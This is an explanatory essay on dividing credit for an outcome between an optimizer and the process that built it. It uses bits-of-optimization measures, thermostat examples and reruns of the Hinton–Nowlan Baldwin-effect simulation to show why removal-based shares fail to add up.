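# Dividing credit for an outcome between an optimizer and the process that built it

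## What optimization is, and what it means for optimizers to be nested

A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees Celsius through a winter night. An engineer designed the thermostat, and natural selection produced the engineer's brain. All three contributed to the room's temperature, which raises the question of how much each contributed. The same question comes up wherever a process that steers outcomes has produced something that also steers outcomes. In AI, for example, a training algorithm adjusts a program's parameters until the program performs well, and the program then acts on its own. Dividing the credit in such cases first requires an account of what is being divided. The theory of optimization offers one that lets us measure it as a number.

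### Steering toward unlikely outcomes

In mathematics, to optimize is to find the maximum or minimum of a function. Writers on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, use the word more widely. *Optimization*, a page of the wiki that Alex Altair writes for the research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. An outcome looks optimized when it ranks high on some ordering of outcomes from worse to better (the *target*) and would have been unlikely if the optimizer had not been acting. The *default distribution* is the set of probabilities that the possible outcomes would have had without the optimizer's action.

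The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a Toyota Corolla in his essay *Optimization* (2008). A Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them would make even a wheeled cart. Shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always leave the car without working air conditioning. The Corolla is heavily optimized because its designers had to find a tiny region of the space of possible designs to get a working car at all. It is still not optimal, since the same atoms could make a faster and safer car.

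Yudkowsky turns this into a measure, which he sets out at length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that actually occurred. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high on the target, and add up their default probabilities. The smaller the sum, the smaller the region hit. Because these probabilities get absurdly small, he takes a logarithm:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least this well)

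Each bit of optimization halves the probability that an unoptimized try would do as well. A result that only one unoptimized try in a million would match represents 19.9 bits, according to Yudkowsky's reference entry *Optimization* (2026).

A small case shows how this goes. Suppose that a room without heating control is equally likely to end the night in any of eight temperature bands, each three degrees wide, running from 4 up to 28 degrees. The occupant ranks the eight bands for comfort, and the band from 19 to 22 comes top. If the room ends up there, the default probability of doing at least this well is 1/8, and −log₂(1/8) is 3 bits. The second-best band scores 2 bits, since two bands out of eight are at least that good. The worst band scores 0. (This is why the measure uses "at least this well" and not the probability of the exact outcome. Every band has a probability of 1/8, so on the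 exact version the most miserable night would also score 3 bits.)

A thermostat is not perfectly reliable. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, extends the definition from outcomes to actions by taking the expected number of bits. A device that reaches the best band on three nights out of four and the second-best on the fourth would average 2.75 bits a night.

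### The measure has no term for an author

The score depends on both the target and the default distribution. A landlord who cares only about the fuel bill ranks colder bands higher, so the 19-to-22 band comes sixth out of eight and the same night scores about 0.4 bits. The score also changes if we keep the occupant's target but suppose that, without the thermostat, the heater would have stayed on permanently and ruled out the four coldest bands. The default probability of the best band is then 1/4, and the score drops to 2 bits.

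Neither input identifies who or what did the steering, and the score of a single outcome doesn't even show that anything did. A random draw from the eight bands scores about 1.1 bits on average, and the full 3 bits one time in eight. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a sharper version of this point by comparing the measure to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme. If any optimizer that might be present would reliably produce 100 bits or more, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The score measures only the result, so finding its source takes further assumptions about what the candidate sources would have done.

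Yudkowsky describes the number as how surprised one would be by the outcome if no optimization process were present. Somebody who knows about the thermostat won't be surprised to find the room at 20 degrees, but this doesn't lower the score, which measures surprise under that hypothesis rather than the person's actual surprise. When there are several optimizers, the hypothesis is ambiguous. It could remove only the thermostat, or the engineer and therefore the thermostat, or natural selection and therefore anyone who would mind the cold. Each version has a different default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that working out the default distribution is basically the entire problem. That seems too strong for a single optimizer in a simple room, but it's close to right for a stack of optimizers.

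Credit is similarly hard to divide when an optimizer acts repeatedly. Bits from independent events add, so a thermostat that hits the best band on 365 independent nights has accumulated 1,095 bits. It is not obvious whether to credit these bits to the device's operation each night or to the engineer's single afternoon of design. Yudkowsky notes the same ambiguity in Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because its programmers only had to build the machine once, while the machine had to optimize each game separately.

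When a reader of the 2008 essay objected that a car builder's success depends on the surrounding society and its discoveries, Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than optimizers. A nuclear power plant, he wrote, takes an economy and a history of science. That is a sensible way to talk about the whole, but it doesn't divide the credit among the parts. In the Dovetail wiki's page *Optimizer*, Altair goes further and warns against assuming that some "thing" must be doing the optimization we observe. He allows that one may sometimes attribute it to a particular region of a system, if changing that region alone determines whether the system climbs the ordering, but he doubts that this test is always sufficient.

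### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Optimizers are *nested* when one of them produced or shaped the next. The *builder* is the process that did this, and the *built optimizer* is the result, which then steers outcomes itself. Nesting in this sense doesn't depend on physical containment, so an engineer and the thermostat they designed are nested even though neither is inside the other.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known treatment of nested optimizers in AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and, if the trained system is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"). To count as an optimizer in their sense, a system must search internally through a space of options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.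 A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but it is not an optimizer because it does no such search. The only optimizer in this example is the human who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

By this standard, neither the bottle cap nor the thermostat is an optimizer. The thermostat compares a reading with a set point and closes a switch, without considering alternatives. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), responded that "optimizer" covers two kinds of things, roughly those that search among options (selection) and those that steer a situation as it unfolds (control), and that limiting the discussion to selection isn't obviously right. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system to include both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it works on. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* states that no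 formal definition is generally accepted. A reply in a 2026 forum discussion, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, argues that a thing is more optimizer-like the more reliably it converges on a target from different starting points and despite obstacles. A thermostat keeps working through a cold snap or with a window open but not in a power cut, which would make it a modest optimizer on this view.

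The need to divide credit is a good reason to prefer the wider usage. If a thermostat can't be an optimizer, then the engineer is the only optimizer left to credit with the warm room, by definition and before anyone has examined the case. It seems better to count the thermostat as an optimizer and then work out how much credit it deserves, even if that is very little.

### Three running cases

Examples of a builder and the optimizer it built include natural selection and the brain, an engineer and a thermostat, and a training run and a trained policy (the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions). These pairs differ in ways that affect how credit is divided between builder and optimizer.

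Builders differ in whether they are still at work while the optimizer they built acts. The engineer may have died years before the cold night. Training normally stops before the policy goes into use, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that the policy's direct output then no longer depends on the objective it was trained on. If someone resumes training, the builder is at work again. Natural selection never stops, but it works on lineages. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes brains and many other systems as having a slow outer level of optimization and a fast inner one, with the outer level learning only from crude outcomes such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive success. Evolution plays no role at "runtime" within one human life, according to the essay.

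The builders also differ in foresight. An engineer can predict that a thermostat design will overheat the room and reject it before anyone builds it. Natural selection can't do this. It retains chance mutations that have already worked. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error from their current values, and it has no model of what the finished policy will do in the world. But people choose the objective and the training data, usually with a fairly clear idea of what they want. The AI case therefore has two builders, people with foresight and a training algorithm without it, and "the builder" can mean either.

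Built optimizers differ in whether they search when they act. A thermostat only reacts. A human brain can search by comparing plans, and it can come up with things that have no precedent in its evolutionary history, such as computers. Most organisms don't do this. Plants, in Hubinger and colleagues' example, follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and a beaver building a typical dam may be closer to a thermostat than to an engineer. Trained policies also differ in this way. An image classifier generally performs no search of its own, whereas TreeQN, a game-playing system that Hubinger and colleagues also discuss, was deliberately designed to search a tree of possible future states before it chooses a move. Determining whether a given policy searches requires looking inside it.

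### Four things that "who gets the credit?" can mean

Philosophers disagree about whether causes of a single event can contribute to different degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) raised the issue about their own five-author article in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, defend degrees of causation, partly because psychologists have found that people reason in such terms and partly because degrees are useful in science. The psychological evidence doesn't show that people all mean the same thing by "how much", and for nested optimizers they could mean at least four things.

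Someone dividing credit may want to know what explains the outcome. The philosopher Fred Dretske separates two kinds of cause, most briefly in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004). A triggering cause is the event just before the effect, and a structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the distinction with a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the heater, and it triggers the heater rather than the washing machine because of how someone wired the system long before. The two explanations answer different questions, so they don't compete for shares of the credit. The structuring cause is also not always the deeper explanation. Ludwig asks the reader to imagine a person who has existed for only five minutes. One could still explain what that person does by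 citing reasons, even though the person has no builder or history. Ludwig uses this case against Dretske's attempt to treat reasons as structuring causes.

A second meaning concerns whose goal the outcome served. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its builder optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for, if anything. The two are nearly the same in a thermostat, but they can differ in a brain. For example, a person who decides not to have children may be pursuing their own goal very well while doing very badly by the criterion natural selection applies.

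The question can also be about where the information that singled out one temperature band from eight came from. The engineer may have fixed the set point at the factory, or the occupant may have turned a dial. The power cable didn't supply that information, although the room would be cold without the cable.

The remaining meaning of credit is the difference a level made, or how much worse the result would be without the thermostat, the engineer, or the cable. This is a causal question. Moral and legal credit (praise, blame, patents, liability) also depend on duties and intentions, so a count of bits can't settle them. The obvious way to measure causal credit in bits is to subtract the score without a level from the score with it, but doing this one level at a time gives shares that don't add up to the total.

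## Removing one level at a time gives shares that do not add up

The subtraction needs a score for every combination of levels, including combinations that never occurred. Call this score v. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the levels present raise the chance of success over blind chance. The *removal test* credits a level with whatever the score loses when that level goes:

credit of the builder = v(both) − v(built optimizer alone)

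credit of the built optimizer = v(both) − v(builder's structure alone)

The idea is familiar from everyday talk about making a difference. *Shapley values* (NunoSempere, 2019) defines a person's impact the same way, as the value of the world with that person minus its value without them. The formula doesn't specify what "removed" means, which matters a great deal, but the shares fail to add up even when everyone agrees on a meaning.

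### Joint effects and duplicated effects

Suppose that a machine has 1,024 possible settings and only one of them works. A builder has given a program some structure that favors the right region of settings, and the program can also search. A blind pick succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so v(neither) is 0. Structure alone succeeds once in 256 tries, four times as often, which is 2 bits. Search alone succeeds once in 512 tries, which is 1 bit. Together they always succeed, which is 10 bits. These numbers are invented, but structure and search often achieve much more together than separately.

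Removing the builder's structure lowers the score from 10 bits to 1, so the builder gets 9 bits of credit. Removing the search lowers it to 2, so the built optimizer gets 8 bits, and the two shares add up to 17 bits for a 10-bit result.

It's easy to see where the extra 7 bits come from. Separately, the two levels are worth 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The other 7 appear only when both are present, which is an *interaction*: what one level contributes depends on whether the other is there. Removing either level destroys all 7 of these bits, so the test counts them twice. In general, the two credits add up to

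v(both) + [v(both) − v(structure alone) − v(search alone)]

and the part in brackets is the interaction. The test gives sensible shares only when this is zero. If the two levels together had scored 3 bits, for example, the builder would have received 2 and the built optimizer 1. (Whether there is an interaction also depends on the choice to measure in bits, which is one reason to doubt that there are any shares to find.)

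Adding levels one at a time avoids the double counting, but each level's share then depends on the order. If the builder's structure is added first, it gets 2 bits and the search gets the remaining 8. If the search is added first, it gets 1 bit and the structure gets 9. The shares add up to 10 bits in either order, but the builder's share is a fifth of the total in one and nine tenths in the other. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each level's share over the orders.

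Overcounting can also lead people to choose badly. In one of NunoSempere's examples, two donors, Alice and Bob, jointly produce 15 units of value, and each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so their impacts sum to 30. If they gave to separate projects instead, they would produce 20 units, with an impact of 10 each. A donor who wants the largest removal credit will choose the joint project, even though it produces 5 fewer units in total.

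The opposite error occurs when either level would have been enough. For example, an animal with an inborn fear of snakes might have learned the same fear from its mother anyway. Suppose the inborn structure alone scores 10 bits, the learning alone scores 10 bits, and both together score 10 bits. Removing either one leaves the score at 10, because the other still produces the fear. Each level therefore gets 0 bits of credit, which leaves all 10 bits unassigned, and the interaction is now −10.

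This happens whenever each level is good enough to succeed by itself, because a chance of success can't go above 1 and so neither level can add to the other. If a builder improves the structure until it works without any search, the search's credit shrinks to zero, even though the search is as good as before. If the search could already succeed alone, the builder gets no credit for the improvement either.

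### When removing the builder removes what it built

In the example of the machine settings, the search could still run without the builder's structure. Removing a real builder often removes the optimizer too, as there would be no thermostat without the engineer. That leaves v(neither) = 0, so the builder's credit is 10 − 0 = 10 bits, the whole result. Switching off the optimizer still leaves the builder's structure in place, so the optimizer's credit is still 10 − 2 = 8 bits. The two credits now total 18 bits.

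The builder would get full credit whatever the built optimizer did. If a brilliant engineer replaced the thermostat and spent the night adjusting the heater by hand, the engineer's parents would still get 10 bits out of 10, and so would their parents. Everything earlier that the outcome depended on gets full credit, back to the formation of the Earth. The 10 bits therefore show that the builder was a necessary earlier cause, but they don't measure how well it built.

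Epidemiologists face the same problem with risk factors. Their usual measure, the population attributable fraction, is the share of disease that would disappear if an exposure were removed. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions can sum to more than 100%. One reason, according to *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, is that some risk factors act through others. Smoking, inactivity and a poor diet act partly through obesity, cholesterol and blood pressure, so the same heart attack can be attributed to all of them.

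### Three premises that can't all hold

The removal test seems like a way to divide credit because it is natural to accept all of the following:

1. A level's credit is what its removal costs.
2. The credits of the levels add up to the whole result.
3. One can remove each level while leaving the other in place.

If the two levels score 2 and 1 alone and 10 together, and a level's credit is the drop in score when it is removed, the credits are 9 and 8, which add up to 17 instead of 10. If the levels are redundant, removing either one leaves the score at 10, so both credits are 0 and their sum is too small. Dependence raises a different problem, because one cannot remove the builder and keep what it built.

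Dropping the requirement that credits add up to 100% works well for deciding what to protect or where to intervene. Each link in a ten-link chain could be called wholly responsible for the chain's holding, for a total of 1,000%. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* even treats the surplus as an opportunity, since a disease with several causes offers several ways to prevent it. But the credits are then no longer shares of the outcome. They measure what would be lost without each part, which leaves open how much of the outcome was due to that part.

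If the shares must add up, we cannot define a level's credit as the value lost when that level is removed, at least when the levels interact, and we need another formula. When the levels depend on each other, any formula that uses v(built optimizer alone) also requires someone to specify what that situation is. For a thermostat, they would have to say how it came to exist without an engineer designing it.

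### A case where researchers ran the removals

The scores in these examples are invented. A well-known simulation of evolution and learning is a good way to check whether the same thing happens in a working system. Natural selection is the builder, learning is the built optimizer, and several researchers have run the simulation with one of them missing.

The simulation concerns the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Animals don't pass what they learn to their offspring through their genes, but the ability to learn can still steer evolution by keeping alive animals whose genes are only partly right. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with simulated organisms that each have 20 switches (connections in a small neural network). Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations is useful, and a combination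 with 19 switches right is worth no more than one with none right.

Each switch has its own gene, which comes in three variants. One fixes the switch in the right position, one fixes it in the wrong position, and one leaves it open. An organism learns by setting all its open switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits the right combination. This learning is deliberately very crude. The organism gets no hint from its failures, although it must recognize success.

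Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the fitness formula:

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

where i is the number of the trial on which the organism succeeds. An organism born with all 20 switches right needs no trials and scores 20. One that succeeds on trial 200 scores 16.2, and one that never succeeds scores 1. The population has 1,000 organisms, whose genes start out one quarter right, one quarter wrong and one half open. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each child takes the first stretch of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits none of the switch settings its parents learned.

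*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) restates the model and reports that, with both processes running, the wrong variants disappear within about 20 generations. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney reads the original graph as showing about 55% of the genes right and 45% open after 50 generations. With that mix, an organism has eleven switches right from birth and nine left to learn, and its expected fitness is about 11.6. Hinton and Nowlan compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. An organism with no wrong genes and not too many open switches will probably find the right setting in its lifetime, so selection can favor it long before any organism is born with the complete solution.

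Without learning, there are only right and wrong variants. If these are equally common, each newborn has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of having every variant right, and near misses are no fitter than other failures. Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms amount to only 50,000 tries, as Turney points out, so the search will probably not find the solution, and expected fitness stays at about 1. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

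Removing selection instead leaves the genes at their starting proportions. A newborn then has no wrongly fixed switches with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and the other 99.7% can't succeed however long they try. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, estimates that about 2 newborns in 1,000 succeed. This is too high, because each switch is right on any single trial with probability 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. All twenty are therefore right with probability 1/2²⁰, and the chance of success in 1,000 trials is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or just under 1 in 1,000. For newborns with no wrong genes, Belew uses ten open switches, the average for all newborns, but this group averages more than thirteen. Correcting for that lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,800.

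These figures convert into bits if success means that an organism finds the right setting at some point in its life, and blind chance means trying one random setting.

| What is present | Chance that an organism succeeds | v, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Learning alone | about 1 in 1,800 | 9.2 |
| Selection alone, if it never finds the solution | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0 |
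| Both, after 50 generations | about 86% | 19.8 |

The removal test credits selection with 19.8 − 9.2 = 10.6 bits and learning with 19.8 − 0 = 19.8 bits. These shares add up to 30.4 bits for a 19.8-bit result, the same kind of overcounting as in the invented example. Learning gets credit for the full result, even though learning alone would have left all but one organism in 1,800 with nothing.

### How the shares changed when others reran it

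The zero for selection alone rests on two claims in the 1987 paper. The first is that blind search wouldn't find the solution. The second is that mating would break up the solution even if search found it, because a child of one perfect parent and one ordinary parent would usually inherit some wrong genes. Hinton and Nowlan put a perfect parent's expected number of perfect children below 1 without learning, so the solution would die out each time it appeared.

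Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, checked the second claim and found it wrong for a population that starts with half its genes right. A child of a perfect parent and a random one is perfect with probability about 1/19. But a perfect organism is 20 times as fit as the others and mates correspondingly often, so it has about two perfect children on average, and the solution spreads quickly once it appears. In 100 runs without learning, the solution took over the population 14 times within 150 generations. In a larger set of runs, which continued until the population had settled one way or the other, the estimated probability of a takeover was 17.2%.

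That changes the division of credit completely. A 17.2% chance of success is worth about 17.5 bits, so selection alone now scores 17.5 instead of 0. Learning's removal credit falls from 19.8 bits to 2.3, while selection keeps its 10.6. The total is 12.9 bits for a 19.8-bit result, so the test has gone from overcounting to undercounting. (The 17.5 bits is the score for an average over runs. Most runs without learning still end with nothing, and a person who saw only a few of them could easily conclude that the problem was unsolvable.)

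Learning's share has dropped by almost nine tenths only because the estimate of what would have happened without learning has changed. The simulation with both levels present is the same as before. This seems like a serious defect in a measure of what learning contributed to the actual result, though a defender of the test could say that the drop just corrects a mistake about how much learning mattered.

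Santos and colleagues also noted that learning adds many tries. A thousand organisms with up to 1,000 trials each can test about a million settings in a generation, whereas without learning they test a thousand. With a population of 100,000 and no learning, the solution took over in 28 generations on average. Part of learning's apparent contribution therefore comes from the number of attempts, and learning would get less credit in a comparison that used more organisms to replace the lost attempts.

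*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017), a later paper by two of the same researchers, pushed the estimate back up. They argued that the earlier simulations had shown only that selection favors learning, while the Baldwin effect also requires the learned trait to become innate. They therefore counted a run as a success only if the right variant took over at all 20 genes. With learning and the original starting proportions, 16.7% of runs succeeded. Without learning, about 1 run in 10 million would succeed, a figure they extrapolated from runs with more favorable starting proportions. The ratio between these two success rates is equivalent to nearly 21 bits.

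But 16.7% is almost the same as the 17.2% that Santos and colleagues found *without* learning. On that comparison, learning gets almost no credit. The discrepancy comes from what happens to the open switches when learning is removed. Santos and colleagues in effect replaced the open variants with an even mix of right and wrong ones, so half the genes are right. Fontanari and Santos left the open variants in place, where they are useless to an organism that can't learn, so only a quarter of the genes are right. Both are reasonable readings of "the same simulation without learning", but the choice between them changes learning's credit by about 21 bits, which is more than the entire result in the table.

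Learning can have a negative share. Fontanari and Santos found that when open variants are rare at the start and nearly half the genes are already right, learning lowers the chance that the right genotype takes over. An organism that can learn the last few settings does almost as well as one born with them, which weakens selection for making them innate.

In Harvey's table, expected fitness is 20 with no open switches, 19.962 with one, and 19.392 with five. Replacing a right gene with an open one hardly lowers expected fitness, because the organism can learn the right setting. The right gene and learning are therefore redundant at the level of a single switch, and since selection responds to the difference a gene makes, it hardly favors the right gene. This leaves a large role for chance. Harvey traced the genes of the first successful organism and found that within about ten generations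 they typically made up half or more of the gene pool, including whichever switches that organism happened to have open. In 20 of Harvey's runs, between 6% and 20% of the genes were still open after 500 generations. Belew's replication had leveled off at about 30%, and the original graph at about 45%. Harvey couldn't account for the 45% figure, and suggested that it might reflect a quirk of the program or a graph drawn by hand.

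Selection fixed eleven of the finished organism's switches according to the original figures and sixteen to nineteen according to Harvey's, so even the division of labor in that organism is uncertain. Counting switches would assign credit without removing anything, but it would give learning a larger share whenever genetic drift happened to leave a switch open.

Houghton's commentary adds cooperation as another possible contributor. Houghton drops learning and puts the organisms into random groups of four, where a group succeeds if at least one member has the right gene for each of the 20 switches. Starting from a population with 30% of its genes right, the average rises quickly to 16 right genes and then slowly approaches 20. Cooperation can therefore guide evolution in much the same way as learning. Houghton sees no reason why the two couldn't operate together, and if they did, removing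 either one might make very little difference because the other would still guide evolution.

Researchers still regard the 1987 simulation as a landmark. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) describes it as the first computational demonstration of the Baldwin effect, and adds that the size of the effect is sensitive to the kind of learning and to how fitness varies between genotypes. This sensitivity is the main difficulty in dividing credit.

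The simulation still has learners when selection is off, but only because its designers put the open variants and the ability to recognize the right setting into the first generation by hand. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. In nature, selection presumably produced that ability, and removing selection would remove learning too. Then v would fall to 0, and selection's credit would rise from 10.6 bits to the full 19.8.

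### Credit for things that optimize nothing

Even if the shares did add up, the removal test would give some of them to the wrong things. For example, it gives a bottle cap a large share of the credit for keeping water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would probably spill or evaporate, but Hubinger and colleagues declined to call the cap an optimizer. The AI researcher Daniel Filan used this example, which came from Abram Demski, to argue against definitions that call a system an optimizer if some objective is achieved much better with the system than without it.

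A defender of such definitions can reply that a cap is too simple to count, because it is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something pursuing a goal. Filan's other example, the liver, is meant to avoid this reply, since a liver is complicated. If Filan's liver stopped working, Filan would die and stop earning money, so under the removal test the liver gets credit for a good part of Filan's bank balance. It's also hard to think of anything else the liver could do, with the rest of the body as it is, that would make the balance much higher. The liver therefore looks like an almost perfect optimizer of bank balances, which is a silly description of an organ that breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

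One response is that both objects come from real optimizers, so the definition has correctly detected optimization in whatever produced them. Filan objected that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that the Earth's crust came from something that was optimizing the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

A more promising reply is that we should credit effects through whatever mediates them. The liver affects the bank balance only by keeping its owner healthy, so it gets credit for the health, and the person who goes to work gets credit for turning health into money. Most people would describe the situation this way. The reply needs a stopping point, though, because the liver affects health only through particular chemical reactions. If we always moved credit to the nearest effect, we could say only that the liver produces exactly the physical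 effects it produces. To prevent this, the person who proposed the reply suggested penalizing complicated descriptions, and noted that the penalty might depend on who is describing. "It keeps you healthy" is the simplest useful account for most people, while a medical scientist may find the account in terms of toxins just as simple and more accurate.

Mediation also partly helps with nested optimizers. An engineer warms the room only through the thermostat, so the engineer gets credit for the thermostat and the thermostat gets credit for the warmth. The engineer and the engineer's ancestors no longer get credit for the whole result just because they came first. But the rule now favors whatever came last. The thermostat warms the room only through the heater, so the heater would take the thermostat's credit for the warmth. The bottle cap also keeps its credit, because it holds the water in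 directly and there is no later link to pass the credit to.

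## What to put in place of the level that is removed

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning gets either about 21 bits of credit or almost none, depending on what replaces the genes that learning used. Removing any level requires the same choice, because something else then happens in its place. The definitions that Filan criticizes in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* compare the actual result with the result if the system "didn't exist, or were doing some other random thing". Those are two different baselines, and there are several more.

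### Candidate baselines for one thermostat

Suppose that a thermostat always brings the room to the best of the eight temperature bands. Its credit is then −log₂ of the chance that its replacement would do the same. With some invented chances, the credit looks like this:

| What replaces the thermostat | Chance of the best band | Credit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| An inert object that leaves the heater on | 1 in 4 | 2 |
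| An inert object that leaves the heater off | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| A switch that flips at random | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Last year's model | 3 in 4 | 0.4 |
| The model another engineer would have designed | 19 in 20 | 0.07 |

Replacing the thermostat with "nothing" is not a neutral choice, because it leaves two bare wires that either touch or don't, and each possibility is one of the inert cases. If the wires are as likely to touch as not, the chance of the best band is about 1 in 8, as in the first row. The random switch does surprisingly well because it runs the heater about half the time and somebody chose a heater of a sensible size for the room.

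The engineer's credit changes in the same way. It is 3 bits if the alternative is no thermostat, but 0.07 bits if the alternative is the next engineer. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the value of having a thermostat in the room, and the second measures the value of having this engineer rather than another.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* led to an exchange about whether such comparisons are objective. One side gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the chance of a tidy room without the robot is 1 in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits, and a controlled experiment with two equally messy rooms can replace the imagined world without the robot. The experiment makes the number objective, but only after someone has chosen the control. If the control room has an owner who would have tidied it half the time, the robot scores 1 bit. Another commenter suggested fixing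 in advance a distribution over what could be in the optimizer's place, which at least makes the choice explicit.

### Why nesting makes the choice harder

When one optimizer builds another, most baselines that could replace the built one contain some of the builder's work. If we compare a brain, which evolution built, with no brain, it gets credit for everything its owner does, including breathing. A baseline of random behavior is harder to define. If we scramble the brain's atoms, we get inert matter, which is equivalent to no brain. If we scramble only the connections between neurons, we get a useless brain, but it is still an evolved organ, made of living cells with a blood supply and with muscles to control. The more of this evolved structure we leave in the baseline, the less credit remains for the actual brain.

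For a trained policy, a network with random parameters is an easy stand-in, since training usually starts from one. But people chose the network's architecture, so this baseline includes their choices. Such a network might also choose the same action every time, unlike a policy that acts at random. Comparing the trained policy with a version saved partway through training gives credit only for the training after that point. The most likely substitute may be a policy from a second training run with a different random seed. If that policy would have done about as well, the first run gets almost no credit.

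Natural selection has no comparable substitute. Evolution happened only once, and there was no second evolutionary process to replace it. A world without evolution would have no brains to compare with ours, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of a brain arising some other way. One could imagine a world with mutation and inheritance but no selection, or a world that shuffles atoms at random, but these would give enormous and very different numbers of bits, and nobody could check them.

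A builder that is still at work causes a further problem, because it may supply the substitute. If a thermostat breaks while its engineer is alive, the most likely replacement is another thermostat by the same engineer. Compared with that replacement, the original gets almost no credit for a warm room, although it did all the switching. The same thermostat can get more credit after its engineer dies, even though it works no differently.

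### Forgetting an optimizer selectively

So far we have assumed that someone knows what to remove. *Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) argues that this is a large assumption. Yudkowsky had described a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can predict that they will reach the airport, but not any of the turns along the way. We might measure the friend's optimization by comparing the actual drive with one that turns at random at each intersection.

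Demski points out that this baseline differs from what the visitor believes. The visitor is unsure about each turn but expects to reach the airport whichever turns the friend takes, because the visitor trusts the friend to know the way. To construct the baseline, the visitor must forget the friend's competence while keeping every other belief fixed. Demski suspects that an algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, the measure could be used only to check an optimizer that someone had already located.

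Altair replied that selective forgetting doesn't feel so strange, because people who admire a friend's competence can imagine what a typical person would have done and look at the difference. Demski agreed that people do this, but doubted that it has a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't rely on some other way to detect agents.

A check may be enough for dividing credit, since anyone who asks about the engineer and the thermostat has already named both. Deciding how much to forget is still difficult, because someone who forgets the thermostat but remembers that a competent engineer lives in the building will still expect a warm room.

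In Demski's own proposal, which requires no forgetting, Alice *endorses* Bob as pursuing a goal if she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal after learning what Bob chose. This gives a yes or no, but Demski also suggests a ranking, in which Alice places Carol above Bob if she would follow Carol even after hearing Bob's choice, but would not follow Bob after hearing Carol's.

Demski expected the ranking to be transitive (if Z ranks above Y and Y above X, then Z ranks above X), but a commenter found a counterexample. Alice has to guess a coin flip. Y sees the coin but gets it wrong a quarter of the time. Z gets it wrong once in 100 times. X's choice is independent of the coin and only signals whether Z got it wrong. Alice follows Y over X and Z over Y, but when she hears both Z and X, she overrules Z whenever X signals a mistake. X is useful only alongside Z. Because of this, another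 interaction, endorsement doesn't provide a simple scale for dividing credit either.

### Averaging over starting states

Altair has a proposal that replaces the removed optimizer with an average. Score each state of a system in bits, as before. Then

gain = score at the end − score at the start

counterfactual optimization = gain from this starting state − average gain over a set of starting states

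The second line compares how far this run climbed the ordering with how far such systems normally climb. Altair allows the set to contain either all possible starting states or a sample of them, and the choice matters a lot.

If eight rooms with working thermostats start in the eight different temperature bands, their scores average 1.1 bits at the start and all reach 3 by the end, so the average gain is 1.9 bits. The room that starts in the worst band gains 3 bits, so its counterfactual optimization is 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 bits. The room that starts in the best band gains nothing, so it gets −1.9 bits, even if its thermostat works all night to keep it there. The eight results average exactly zero because every room in the baseline has a thermostat.

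If almost all the rooms in the set lack thermostats, their temperatures drift and the average gain is about zero. The eight rooms with thermostats then get an average credit of 1.9 bits. Altair pointed out in the exchange with Demski that the optimizer is still in the average, but the many other trajectories outweigh it. This method doesn't require deleting anything, but somebody still has to choose the set, and that choice can move the thermostat's average credit from zero to 1.9 bits.

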